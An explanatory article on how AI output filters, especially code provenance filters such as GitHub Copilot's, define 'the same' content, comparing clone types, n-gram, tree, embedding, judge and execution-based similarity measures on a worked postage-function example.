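# When output filters and people disagree about what counts as the same content

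## What does an output filter compare, and what can "the same" mean?

An output filter checks what an AI system has generated and can block, change or label a response before or while the user receives it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes growing use of systems that combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors.

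One such filter is Guard, which *PLLuM* (2025) describes for a family of Polish language models. Guard passes the user's request to the model and checks the model's answer against its rules before the user sees anything. If the answer fails a rule, Guard can send the model a repair prompt and check the revised answer, or return a fixed text instead.

Some output filters test a response for a property, such as whether it contains an insult. Others test whether it matches existing content. A provenance filter checks for existing works that match the output, to block the output or name its source. A safety filter checks for harmful material, either with a trained classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) or by comparing the output with known harmful items.

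An output filter needs a rule for when two pieces of content are the same, and people may disagree with the result. Suppose a student takes a classmate's program and renames every variable. Most teachers would call that a copy, but a filter that compares the two files character by character would not match them. When a filter's rule and a person's judgement differ, the filter may let copied material through or block independent work, and people may disagree about which of these has happened.

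Program code is a good place to study the problem. Software engineers have searched large systems for duplicated code since the early 1990s, and they have had to write definitions of duplication that a tool can apply.

### The parts of a matching filter

A matching filter compares content against a reference collection, which is a set of works or other items. It uses a similarity measure to score how alike two pieces of content are, and treats them as the same if the score is above a threshold.

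*CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of defences against copyright leaks from language models, applies two rules to the same collection of protected texts. The first counts a response as a literal leak if it contains more than half of the protected passage verbatim. The second counts it as a non-literal leak if its similarity in meaning to the passage scores above a threshold. The benchmark sets this threshold using neutral text, so that only about one neutral passage in a thousand should exceed it by chance.

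A response that retells a protected passage in different words would pass the literal rule but could fail the other one. A response that copied 45% of a poem word for word would also pass the literal rule, though the poet might well object. The collection matters just as much, because a filter cannot match a work that is missing from it. A very low threshold does not solve the problem either. *CopyShield* points out that a defence that stops every leak but refuses all factual questions is no more deployable than one that leaks freely.

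Tools that search for duplicated code usually set a minimum length, because a shared line such as `i = i + 1` is not an interesting similarity between two programs. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) gives typical minimums of 6 to 15 lines, or 30 to 100 tokens. A token is the smallest unit that a tool compares, which can be a word, name, number or symbol. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) reports disagreement over the minimum and mentions one researcher who set it at 50 lines.

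### Why a model may output existing text

A language model can output existing text because it has memorised some of its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation, roughly, as the model assigning unusually high probability to a particular training sequence. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so it shrinks fast with length. A model that gives each token of a 50-token passage a 90% chance will produce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. To reproduce long passages reliably, it must be nearly certain of almost every token. Extraction means using a prompt to get the model to reproduce a memorised sequence, and some memorised sequences can't be extracted reliably with any prompt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language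 Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that extractable memorisation rises with the size of the model and with how often a passage recurs in the training data. With some prompts, researchers have extracted large parts of in-copyright books almost word for word, despite safeguards around the model.

A match does not prove memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used a published method to search for prompts that would make the model Llama 2 13B produce a chosen sentence. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Short matches can also occur without memorisation. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, reproduced the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the passages in its training data and about 1.8%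 of comparable passages outside it. So predictable prose explains roughly a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions. A provenance filter with a low enough minimum length would flag those too, because it checks only whether the output matches text in a collection, not why it matches.

Even deciding whether a passage was in the training data requires a definition of sameness. Training a model on a near-duplicate is, for practical purposes, training it on the passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as present if the training data contain any sequence of the same length within a chosen distance of it. A distance of zero requires an exact match, while a larger distance allows near-verbatim matches that differ from the passage by up to that amount.

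### What the filter is for

A filter's operator may want to credit authors and respect their licences, avoid copyright infringement, protect private data or stop known harmful material. No single rule suits all of these aims.

Credit and licensing depend on where the content came from. Many open-source licences let anyone reuse code as long as the author's notice stays with it, and renaming the variables does not change who the author was. A filter for this purpose should probably ignore variable names. It also has to identify the specific source, whereas a filter that only blocks needs only to detect that a source exists.

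Copyright law has its own tests for infringement, and a similarity score is only a proxy for them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, no longer contains a measure aimed at memorisation inside the model, according to COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain. Companies that sign the final version commit instead to safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". That wording sets no percentage or minimum length, and leaves the courts to decide what infringes.

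Private data is often a string, such as a phone number, and exact matching makes sense there because changing one digit makes it somebody else's number. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists searching for sensitive strings and checking for copyrighted text as uses of a verbatim definition of memorisation. But a model could also disclose a diagnosis in words that don't appear in the patient's file, and a string match would miss that.

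For harmful material, the ideal rule would compare effects, which for code means comparing behaviour, because a malicious program does the same damage after someone renames its variables or rewrites its loops. Roy and Cordy list the detection of malicious software among the applications of research on duplicated code, along with plagiarism and copyright infringement, and one definition probably could not serve all of them well. *The Vision of Software Clone Management* (2020) makes a similar point about maintenance, saying that a suitable definition of duplicated code depends partly on the user's goal, such as fixing bugs or reorganising the program.

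### Four types of code clone

Researchers use the term "code clone" for a piece of code that is similar to another. The usual definition comes from the software engineer Ira Baxter, who described clones as segments of code that are "similar according to some definition of similarity". *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) reports that Baxter offered this definition as a joke at a workshop, and that the field has not agreed on a better one.

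It has a scale of four types. The descriptions below follow Svajlenko and Roy. The illustrations come from Roy and Cordy, except the one for Type 2, which is from *Detecting Code Clones* (2016).

| Type | What may differ | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | `if (a >= b)` and `if (a>=b)` |
| Type 2 | Also names and fixed values | `sum = sum + 5` and `total = total + 5` |
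| Type 3 | Also some of the statements | A copied block with the extra line `e = 1;` |
| Type 4 | All of the wording, while the job stays the same | A loop that computes a factorial, and a function that computes it by calling itself |

To find Type 1 and Type 2 clones, a tool first normalises the code by removing differences that supposedly do not matter. It discards spacing and comments for Type 1, and also replaces every name with the same placeholder for Type 2. The two pieces of code are then either identical or not, which is why Svajlenko and Roy call these two types well defined and Types 3 and 4 fuzzy.

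A well-defined rule can still match programs that behave differently. Roy and Cordy start from the fragment `if (a > b) { b++; a = 1; }`. Renaming `a` to `i` and `b` to `j` throughout gives `if (i > j) { j++; i = 1; }`, which behaves exactly like the original. Swapping the new names in the body only gives `if (i > j) { i++; j = 1; }`, a different program that adds one to the larger number instead of the smaller. With placeholders for names, all three fragments look identical, and all three count as Type 2 clones. A narrower category, the parameterised clone, requires consistent renaming and so excludes the last fragment.

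The sharper disagreements concern Types 3 and 4. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul compare the original 1993 definitions by Carter and colleagues with the often-cited 2009 definitions by Roy and colleagues. In 1993, a Type 3 clone was very similar code with small changes to adapt it to a new function. The 2009 definition drops the requirement of a new function and requires changed, added or removed statements, but does not specify how many. A Type 4 clone in 1993 was functionally identical code whose author was possibly unaware that the function already existed. The 2009 definition requires the same computation through different syntax. Two programmers who independently wrote nearly the same function would have produced a Type 4 clone under the 1993 definition, but not under the 2009 one.

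The older definitions of code cloning depend partly on where the code came from. Carter, Frank and Tansley (1994), in *Clone detection in telecommunications software systems*, describe cloning as a primitive form of reuse, in which programmers copy existing blocks of code and adapt them. Later definitions depend only on the two texts. Roy and Cordy give the practical reason that, once development is over, it is difficult to tell which fragment is the original. An output filter has the same difficulty. It can measure resemblance, but a person who asks whether something is a copy often wants to know where it came from.

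Even the definition of Type 1, the simplest category, has shifted. *The Development of a Software Clone Detector*, by Davey, Barson and colleagues, shares two authors with the 1994 report. It allows no changes in Type 1, so a copy with new indentation is Type 2.

Some researchers have tried to define the border between Types 3 and 4 with similarity scores. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) uses a scheme that labels pairs with a similarity from 0.7 up to 0.9 "strongly Type 3" and puts all pairs below 0.5 in a single class of weak Type 3 and Type 4 clones. Below 0.5, then, the score no longer separates a heavily edited copy from new code written for the same job.

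"The same job" is hard to define. Two pieces of code are functionally equivalent if they give the same results for the same inputs, however they are written. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul point to Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, which implies that no procedure can decide this for all programs. Many researchers settle for similar behaviour, and Wagner and colleagues (2016) proposed the term "functionally similar clone" to make that explicit. How similar the behaviour must be is not settled. Svajlenko and Roy leave open whether bubble sort and merge sort, two quite different methods of putting a list in order, are clones.

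### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is content that a filter flags although it is not a copy by the standard in use. A false negative is a copy, by that standard, that the filter lets through. Svajlenko and Roy express this with sets. Let T be all the pairs of code fragments that truly are clones, and D all the pairs that a tool reports. The false positives are the pairs in D but not in T, and the false negatives are the pairs in T but not in D. Two ratios then describe the tool:

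precision = |D ∩ T| / |D|

recall = |D ∩ T| / |T|

Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the true clones that it finds.

Both ratios depend on T, which must come from a source other than the tool. An oracle that judged every pair perfectly could supply it, but nobody has one, and Svajlenko and Roy think it likely that none can exist. Judging every pair takes a lot of labour, since even a small system of 51,000 lines and 1,244 functions yields about a million pairs of functions. More labour would not be enough, because clone experts disagree about what a true clone is, and the same expert may judge the same pair differently at another time. Their judgements may also depend on the task they have in mind.

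A filter's error rate therefore means little unless we know whose standard defines an error. A filter that compares tokens will let the self-calling factorial function through when its collection holds only the loop version. That is a false negative if the standard is behaviour, but correct if the standard is wording. A filter that replaces names with placeholders will flag the fragment with the swapped variables. An engineer looking for code that does the same thing would call that a false positive. A teacher who suspects that a student copied the exercise and made a mistake while disguising it might call the match correct.

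## How does each similarity measure decide that two pieces of code match?

A similarity measure first turns each piece of code into something it can compare, such as a list of tokens or a tree, and then scores what the two have in common. The first step largely decides which differences count. A small example shows how. This Python function returns the postage for a parcel, which is 5 for weights under 10 kilograms and 9 otherwise:

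`def fee(w): return 5 if w < 10 else 9`

Here are four altered versions of it:

```
def cost(kg): return 5 if kg < 10 else 9    # (a) renamed

def fee(w):                                 # (b) rounded
    w = round(w)
    return 5 if w < 10 else 9

def fee(w): return [9, 5][w < 10]           # (c) list

def fee(w): return 5 if w > 10 else 9       # (d) reversed
```

The renamed version changes only the names, and the rounded version rounds the weight first. The list version uses the condition to pick from a list of two numbers, which works because Python treats false as position 0 and true as position 1. The reversed version turns `<` into `>`, so it charges 9 for light parcels and 5 for heavy ones. For whole weights from 1 to 20, the first three always give the same result as the original, while the reversed version does so only at 10.

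### Exact match after normalisation

The simplest measure is the exact comparison that finds Type 1 and Type 2 clones. If normalisation removes only layout and comments, none of the four versions matches the original. If it also replaces every name with `NAME` and every fixed value with `VALUE`, the original becomes `def NAME(NAME): return VALUE if NAME < VALUE else VALUE`. The renamed version takes the same form, so the two match. The other three still don't match, because one has an extra statement, one has a different construction, and the reversed version differs by a single character.

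Replacing fixed values can also produce unwanted matches. A function that returns 100 for ages under 3 and 0 for everyone else has the same form as `fee`, but a company that wanted to protect its postage rates would care about the numbers. Removing layout needs some care too, because, as Svajlenko and Roy point out, some white space has meaning in Python. Indentation shows which lines belong to a loop, so a tool has to keep it.

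### Shared n-grams and BLEU

A measure that tolerates partial matches can count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The original `fee` has 14 tokens and therefore 12 three-token n-grams, beginning with `def fee (` and `fee ( w`. If A and B are the sets of distinct n-grams in two pieces of code, their Jaccard similarity is the shared part divided by the whole:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

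The renamed version changes only three tokens, but each token can be part of three n-grams, so only five of the twelve n-grams stay the same and the score is 5/19 (0.26). The rounded version scores 10/19 (0.53) and the list version 6/21 (0.29). The reversed version scores highest, at 9/15 (0.60), although it is the only one that charges the wrong postage.

Longer n-grams make this worse. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) looks for textual near-duplicates in training data using five-token n-grams and a Jaccard threshold of 0.4. By that rule, the reversed version counts as a duplicate of `fee`, with a score of 6/14 (0.43), and the other three versions do not. The renamed version's score drops to 1/19.

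Jaccard similarity also falls when one piece of code is much longer than the other. Containment, the share of the original's n-grams that appear anywhere in the output, may be more useful for a filter. The rounded version contains 10 of the original's 12 n-grams, so its containment is 0.83. If a model placed `fee` unchanged inside a 500-line program, containment would be 1 and the Jaccard score would be close to 0.

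BLEU is a more elaborate n-gram score, which researchers introduced in 2002 to grade machine translation. *TriGeoBench* (2026), a benchmark for code that draws geometric figures, gives the formula as

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The count is clipped, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating an n-gram more often than the reference does. The weights wₙ are usually 1/4 each for n from 1 to 4. BP is a brevity penalty that prevents a candidate consisting of one correct phrase from getting a perfect score. It equals 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference and shrinks when the candidate is shorter.

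With the original as the reference, the reversed version shares 13 of 14 single tokens, 11 of 13 pairs, 9 of 12 triples and 7 of 11 runs of four. The fourth root of the product of those fractions gives a BLEU score of 0.78. The rounded version scores 0.58, the renamed version 0.47 and the list version 0.45. Meeus and colleagues treat a score of 0.75 or more as near-verbatim, so again only the reversed version would qualify.

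These scores depend on how a tool splits code into tokens. If it splits only at spaces, `w < 10` is three tokens and `w<10` is one. *CFCEval* (2025), a framework for evaluating the security of generated code, refined its tokeniser because whole lines without spaces were counting as single tokens.

Order matters within each n-gram, but single-token measures ignore it. *TriGeoBench* also uses token F1, which combines the share of the candidate's tokens that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the candidate. Swapping the 5 and the 9 in `fee` would reverse the postage without changing this score.

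### Fingerprinting by winnowing

A provenance filter has to compare each output with a whole collection, and storing every n-gram of every work takes too much space. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to store only a few of them and still guarantee finding any match above a chosen length.

The method takes every run of k characters, or k-gram, from the normalised text and converts it into a number called a hash. Different k-grams almost never get the same hash. A rolling hash makes this fast by treating each k-gram as a k-digit number, so the program can get each hash from the previous one by removing the first digit, shifting the rest and adding a new last digit.

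The program then slides a window over the sequence of hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost if there is a tie. The hashes it keeps are the document's fingerprints. In the paper's example, a line from a pop song gives 17 hashes, starting with 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50. With windows of four, the first window is (77, 74, 42, 17) and the program keeps 17. That same 17 is also the smallest hash in the next two windows, so they add nothing. In total, the program keeps five hashes.

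Suppose that each window holds m hashes. Any shared run of at least

t = m + k − 1

characters fills at least one whole window in both documents. The two windows contain the same hashes, so the program picks the same fingerprint from each and finds the match. It never reports a match shorter than k, barring an accidental collision between two hashes.

The program keeps few hashes because neighbouring windows overlap and often share the same smallest hash. Two neighbouring windows of m hashes cover m + 1 hashes in total, and the second window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is at one of the two ends. On random data the chance of that is 2/(m + 1). With m = 100, the program should keep about 2% of the hashes, and Schleimer and colleagues measured 1.99% on 500,000 web pages. They also proved that no method that selects hashes using only the contents of each window can keep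 a smaller fraction than 1.5/(m + 1).

Simpler ways of choosing fingerprints can miss matches. Keeping every fiftieth hash fails if somebody adds one character at the start, because all the positions shift. Keeping every hash divisible by 50 avoids that problem but can leave long stretches of text without a fingerprint. On the same web pages, one such stretch was more than 29,900 characters long.

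The method works on tokens as well as characters. With k = 3 tokens and m = 4, it is certain to find any shared run of at least six tokens. In the `fee` example, it would therefore catch the reversed version, which shares a run of ten tokens with the original, the rounded version, which shares eight, and the list version, which shares seven. The renamed version's longest shared run is five tokens, so the method could miss it. MOSS, a plagiarism detection service that uses winnowing, prevents this by replacing all variable names with a single constant. An earlier version of MOSS checked whether the renaming was consistent, but Schleimer and colleagues found that using one constant and raising k by 1 worked just as well.

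The seven tokens that the list version shares are `def fee ( w ) : return`, which is hardly evidence of copying. A larger k removes such matches. Schleimer and colleagues report from informal trials with MOSS that each type of document seems to have a sharp limit for k. At one value, most matches are likely to be copies, and at a slightly smaller value, many obvious false positives appear. Teachers can also submit the code they handed out with an exercise, and MOSS then ignores any match with it.

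Schleimer and colleagues write that MOSS users have never reported a false positive, by which they mean a hash collision that makes the service match text that is not shared. If two students independently wrote the same 20 lines, the match would be correct by that standard, but a teacher who accused them of copying would be wrong.

### Edit similarity

Edit similarity depends on the smallest number of changes that turn one text into the other. A change can insert, delete or substitute one unit, which may be a character or a token. Meeus and colleagues divide the number of changes, d, by the length of the original, |x|:

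edit similarity = 1 − d(x, y) / |x|

The renamed version of `fee` needs three token substitutions and scores 1 − 3/14, or 0.79. The rounded version needs six insertions and scores 0.57, the list version needs seven changes and scores 0.50, and the reversed version needs one change and scores 0.93.

Renaming lowers edit similarity less than it lowers n-gram scores, because each changed token counts as one edit but alters every n-gram that contains it. Moving code lowers edit similarity more than it lowers n-gram scores. If a programmer moves a block of 50 tokens to the end of a file, edit similarity counts 50 deletions and 50 insertions, while an n-gram measure loses only the few n-grams at the edges of the block.

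### Comparing syntax trees

An abstract syntax tree, or AST, shows the grammatical structure of a program without its layout. The top node of the tree for `fee` is the function definition, with the parameter list and a return statement below it. The return statement holds a conditional expression, which contains a comparison and two possible values. Python's parser, the program that builds the tree, produces 11 nodes for this function, not counting bookkeeping nodes.

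Edit distance works on trees too, with changes that insert, delete or relabel a node. Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, define a score called TSED, for Tree Similarity of Edit Distance. If δ is the smallest total cost of the changes, then

TSED = max(1 − δ / (number of nodes in the larger tree), 0)

With names normalised, the renamed version has the same tree as the original and scores 1.00. The reversed version needs one of its 11 nodes relabelled and scores 0.91. The rounded version adds five nodes, for a total of 16, and scores 0.69. The list version needs six changes in a tree of 12 nodes and scores 0.50. If the tree kept the names, the renamed version would need three nodes relabelled and would drop to 0.73.

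These figures depend on the parser. Python's parser puts the condition before the two values, although the programmer writes it between them. If the tree kept the written order, the list version would need only four changes and would score 0.67. Song and colleagues use a different parser, tree-sitter, which covers many languages and would give different figures. They also let the user set a weight for each kind of change. In a test on Java code, they chose the weights that made TSED agree best with similarity scores from the language model GPT-4.

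Another approach counts matching subtrees, where a subtree is a node together with everything below it. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of matched subtrees by the number in the reference. It first removes the leaves, the nodes at the ends of the branches, because these hold the names of functions and variables. In the tree for `fee`, the leaves also hold the operator and the numbers. Once they are removed, five nodes remain, and therefore five subtrees. The renamed version matches all five, the rounded version four and the list version two. The reversed version also matches all five, so it gets the same score as the original.

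Tree similarity scores vary widely with the method. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) compares vulnerable functions with benign ones. Edit similarity averaged 0.27 over the whole tree and 0.82 over only the part that a security patch had changed. A Jaccard score that ignored hierarchy and order averaged 0.94. With a threshold of 0.8, most of these pairs would match under the Jaccard score but not under whole-tree edit similarity.

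*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) applies edit distance to token sequences, syntax trees and program dependence graphs, which show which parts of a program rely on which others. Such a graph can stay the same when a programmer reorders independent statements. But computing the edit distance between two graphs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

These measures all compare the form of code, whatever representation they use. *Code Roulette* (2025), a study of how a model's code changes when the prompt changes, preferred TSED to BLEU because BLEU gave a poor signal. It also notes that similarly structured code may behave differently, and that code may produce identical outputs despite differences in structure.

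### CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to correct some of BLEU's weaknesses by adding up four scores:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

The first term is ordinary BLEU. The second compares single tokens but gives the language's keywords, such as `return` and `if`, five times the weight of other tokens. The third is the subtree match.

The fourth is a data-flow match, which compares where each variable gets its value. The tool builds a graph with an arrow from each source to the variable that receives its value, and renames the variables in order of appearance so that the programmer's choice of names has no effect. It then divides the number of matched data flows by the total number in the reference code. Ren and colleagues show why this measure is needed with two functions that should compute an average. One returns `y` and the other returns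 `x`, so they give different results, yet they score 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on the subtree match. Their data flows differ because the returned value comes from a different variable.

In another example, a generated Java function has a wrong type, a wrong variable name, an altered constant and a missing bracket. It scores 75.43 on BLEU and 74.91 on the keyword-weighted match. It matches 13 of 21 subtrees and two of three data flows, for scores of 61.90 and 66.67. With equal weights, CodeBLEU is the average of the four scores, 69.73.

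CodeBLEU does not detect the error in the reversed version of `fee`. The weight `w` still comes from the same parameter, and a data-flow graph does not record whether the program compares it with `<` or `>`. Applying the definitions to Python's own tree gives the reversed version 0.78, 0.97, 1 and 1 on the four parts, an average of 0.94. The renamed version averages 0.84, the rounded version 0.80 and the list version 0.66.

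Ren and colleagues chose CodeBLEU's weights for grading generated code. Ten programmers rated programs from 1 to 5 for quality, and the researchers looked for weights that made CodeBLEU's scores follow the ratings. They recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which favour structure and data flow, though weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 did slightly better for fixing bugs. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), which assesses such measures, notes that CodeBLEU was compared with only two other automatic measures, BLEU and exact accuracy. A filter's operator who adopts the recommended weights is using values chosen to match quality ratings, which are not evidence of copying.

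### Cosine similarity of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces for a piece of content, so that items the model treats as similar get similar lists. If u and v are the embeddings of two functions, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity treats each list of numbers as an arrow in space. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of both arrows, so only their directions affect the score. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

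The earlier measures use a written rule for which differences to ignore. With embeddings, the model's training determines that, and nobody can work out the score for `fee` by hand. Two embedding models may also score the same pair differently. An embedding can match a rewritten function to the original even when they share few tokens, but it can also give a high score to code that merely has the same subject.

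Meeus and colleagues describe a function that builds a web address for Baidu's translation service. One model wrote a version that put a random number from a different range into the address and assembled the address differently. In their tests, its output never matched the original's, but four embedding models scored the pair at 0.97 or 0.98, well above the 0.9 threshold the researchers use to find duplicates in meaning. A programmer might also consider the two functions a match, since both prepare the same kind of request.

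### A language model as judge

A language model can also read both pieces of code and return a score, in which case the prompt defines what counts as a match. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score two programs from 0 to 1 by the similarity of their grammatical structure. Under that instruction, the reversed version of `fee` should score high and the list version low. Meeus and colleagues asked whether two functions encode the same logic, which should favour the list version. Their prompt lists two criteria, whether the functions give the same outputs and whether they use the same algorithm or approach. Two sorting programs with different methods would meet only the first, and the model has to decide how to weigh the two. Meeus and colleagues also tried a prompt from earlier research in which the model must classify the pair as equivalent, similar, opposed or unrelated. The reversed `fee`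 might well count as "opposed", which none of the formulas above can represent.

A model used as a judge can score the same code differently each time. In 2024, Song and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on identical sets of programs. The later scores differed from the first by an average of 0.18 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.8, a pair that scored 0.9 on one run could easily fail on the next. A newer model may be more consistent, but the operator of a filter would have to test that. Scores can also change with the prompt. For the function that builds the translation address, three prompts gave scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, which are all high for a function whose output never matched.

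### Running both programs on the same inputs

The most direct test of behaviour is to run both programs. Meeus and colleagues define functional similarity as the share of N test inputs on which the two give the same result:

SIM_func(x, y) = (1/N) · (number of inputs I for which Exec(x, I) = Exec(y, I))

An input here is everything the function reads, including files and settings. A result is everything an observer could detect, including the returned value, printed text, error messages, changes to stored data and requests to other services. This measure ignores names, layout, structure and the choice of algorithm, but it counts a differently worded message on the screen as a mismatch. Meeus and colleagues treat two functions as equivalent if they agree on at least 80% of the inputs, to allow for small differences in rare cases.

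Here are the scores for all four versions of `fee`, leaving out embeddings and judges because their scores depend on the model:

| Measure | Renamed | Rounded | List | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, layout removed | No | No | No | No |
| Exact match, names and values replaced | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jaccard, three-token n-grams | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| BLEU | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
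| Edit similarity on tokens | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Tree edit similarity, names normalised | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Subtree match | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Same result, whole weights 1 to 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

No threshold on any of the text or structure scores would accept the first three versions and reject the reversed one. The example is somewhat unfair, since one character makes up more of a short function than of a long one. But a single wrong operator can also change what a long program does, and it would hardly affect that program's score.

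When programs are compared by running them, the result depends on the inputs. At a weight of 9.7 kilograms, the original charges 5, while the rounded version rounds up to 10 and charges 9. The two disagree from 9.5 up to 10. Ten weights chosen at random between 1 and 20 kilograms would all miss that range about three times in four. A tester who tried only a weight of 10 would also conclude that the reversed version was equivalent.

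Meeus and colleagues guard against weak tests by requiring at least eight valid inputs, at least two different results, and inputs that together run at least 80% of the function's lines. The 80% requirement doesn't help for `fee`, because the function is a single line that any input runs.

Running real code is also difficult because most functions rely on other parts of a program, which a tester has to supply or imitate. When Meeus and colleagues had a language model write test inputs and the missing surroundings for Python functions, with one chance to correct errors, they got a usable result for 12.8% of the functions. A coding agent that could keep correcting its mistakes raised that to 90.2%. It took about two minutes per function for Python and more than four for Rust, which is far too slow for a filter that checks responses while the user waits.

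### Why no program can decide equivalence in general

Running two programs can prove that they differ if one input gives different results, but it usually cannot prove that they are equivalent, because an untested input might still give different results. Analysing the code without running it does not settle whether two programs are equivalent in all cases either.

Suppose a program E could always correctly determine whether any two programs were equivalent. For any program P, we could write a new function that runs P, discards the result and then returns `fee(w)`. This function gives the same results as `fee` if P eventually stops, but never returns if P runs forever. Running E on the new function and `fee` would therefore show whether P stops.

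Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every P. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that applies the first to the second program's code, then stops if the answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops". Either answer would be wrong, so E cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written, if some programs have the property and others lack it. Giving the same results as `fee` is one such property.

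The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but many particular pairs are easy to decide. Anyone who reads Python can see that the renamed version is equivalent to the original. If the weight can only be a whole number from 1 to 20, running all twenty values shows whether the other versions are equivalent too. A tool can also prove equivalence when it is able to and otherwise report "don't know". But a filter has to decide what to do with every response, and treating "don't know" as either a match or a non-match will sometimes be a mistake. In that sense, every measure of meaning a filter could use is an approximation. Experiments are needed to show how closely these approximations follow behaviour in practice.

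### Equivalent code without copying

Even a perfect test of equivalence would not show whether code was copied. If a shop asked ten programmers each to write a function that charges 5 under 10 kilograms and 9 otherwise, all ten functions should be equivalent, and several would probably be very close to `fee`. Svajlenko and Roy mention other reasons for similar code, including the limits of a programming language and coding habits that many programmers share.

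Language models show the same effect. Meeus and colleagues compared a model trained further on a set of functions with the version from before that training. When they gave the earlier version the start of one of these functions, it wrote an equivalent function in up to 6.3% of cases for the language C. Some of these matches may not be independent, since the earlier version could have seen the same or similar code earlier in training. But the figure is still a reason not to treat equivalence as proof that a model copied a particular work. Meeus and colleagues therefore attribute an equivalent function to the further training only if the earlier version failed to produce one.

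Copied code can also behave differently from its source, as when a student makes a mistake while disguising a copy. If the mistake turned `fee` into the reversed version, a test of behaviour would not detect the copying, but BLEU and the tree measures would still match the code to its source.

Details that the task does not require can be better evidence of origin. Any programmer might write a function that charges more for heavy parcels, but a function with the same twelve unusual rates as a competitor's is harder to explain by chance. With this in mind, Meeus and colleagues used a language model to select functions with specific logic, such as business rules, and to exclude textbook algorithms and course exercises. Normalisation that replaces every number with a placeholder would remove evidence such as the matching rates.

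## Which definitions of "the same" do deployed filters use?

Most provenance filters in use look for a shared run of text and ignore what the code does. Their makers describe them for customers, so the descriptions are short and often don't define the key word, "similar". GitHub, the code-hosting company, has published more than most about the filter in its coding assistant, Copilot.

### GitHub Copilot

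Copilot is GitHub's AI coding assistant. According to GitHub's current documentation, its filter compares each suggestion "and the surrounding code of about 150 characters" with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. Users choose in advance whether Copilot discards a matching suggestion or shows it with the address of each matching file and the file's licence, if the filter found one.

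That wording leaves open whether the 150 characters include the suggestion itself. In two announcements, GitHub gave 150 characters as the minimum length of a matching suggestion. Either way, short copies get through. The postage function `fee` has 37 characters, so an exact copy would pass the filter on its own. It might match if the surrounding lines, including any the programmer typed, came from the same public file.

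The index leaves out private repositories and everything published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it lacks the newest code and may still contain code its owner has since deleted. The same suggestion could pass one month and match the next.

When a programmer types in an editor, Copilot gives a reference only for suggestions the programmer accepts. It does not check code the programmer wrote or suggestions the programmer has altered, so the code it checks may differ from what ends up in the program. GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions.

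GitHub adds on its settings page that blocking hides a suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match", but it does not define a near match. The term could cover different spacing, a few changed characters or renamed variables, and each reading would produce a very different filter.

In a sample log entry from GitHub's instructions for viewing references, the matching extract begins `let i = 1; i <= 100; i++) {`, partway through the first line of a loop. A filter that compared syntax trees would be unlikely to start a match there, so this one probably matches runs of characters or tokens.

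The sample code solves Fizz Buzz, a beginner's exercise in printing the numbers from 1 to 100 with multiples of three replaced by "Fizz" and multiples of five by "Buzz". GitHub suggests using it to check that the filter is working, because Copilot typically writes a common solution that matches public code. Few programmers would call that copying. Yet one of the matching files in a sample log is under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a program containing the licensed code to release that program under the same terms. The filter could not identify a licence for another matching file. The user has to work out whether either match matters.

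### From blocking to labelling

GitHub introduced the filter in June 2022 as an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring white space. Later that year, in GitHub's *Preview* of its plans for 2023, the company wrote that blocking did not suit every use. Its example was this line of JavaScript:

`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

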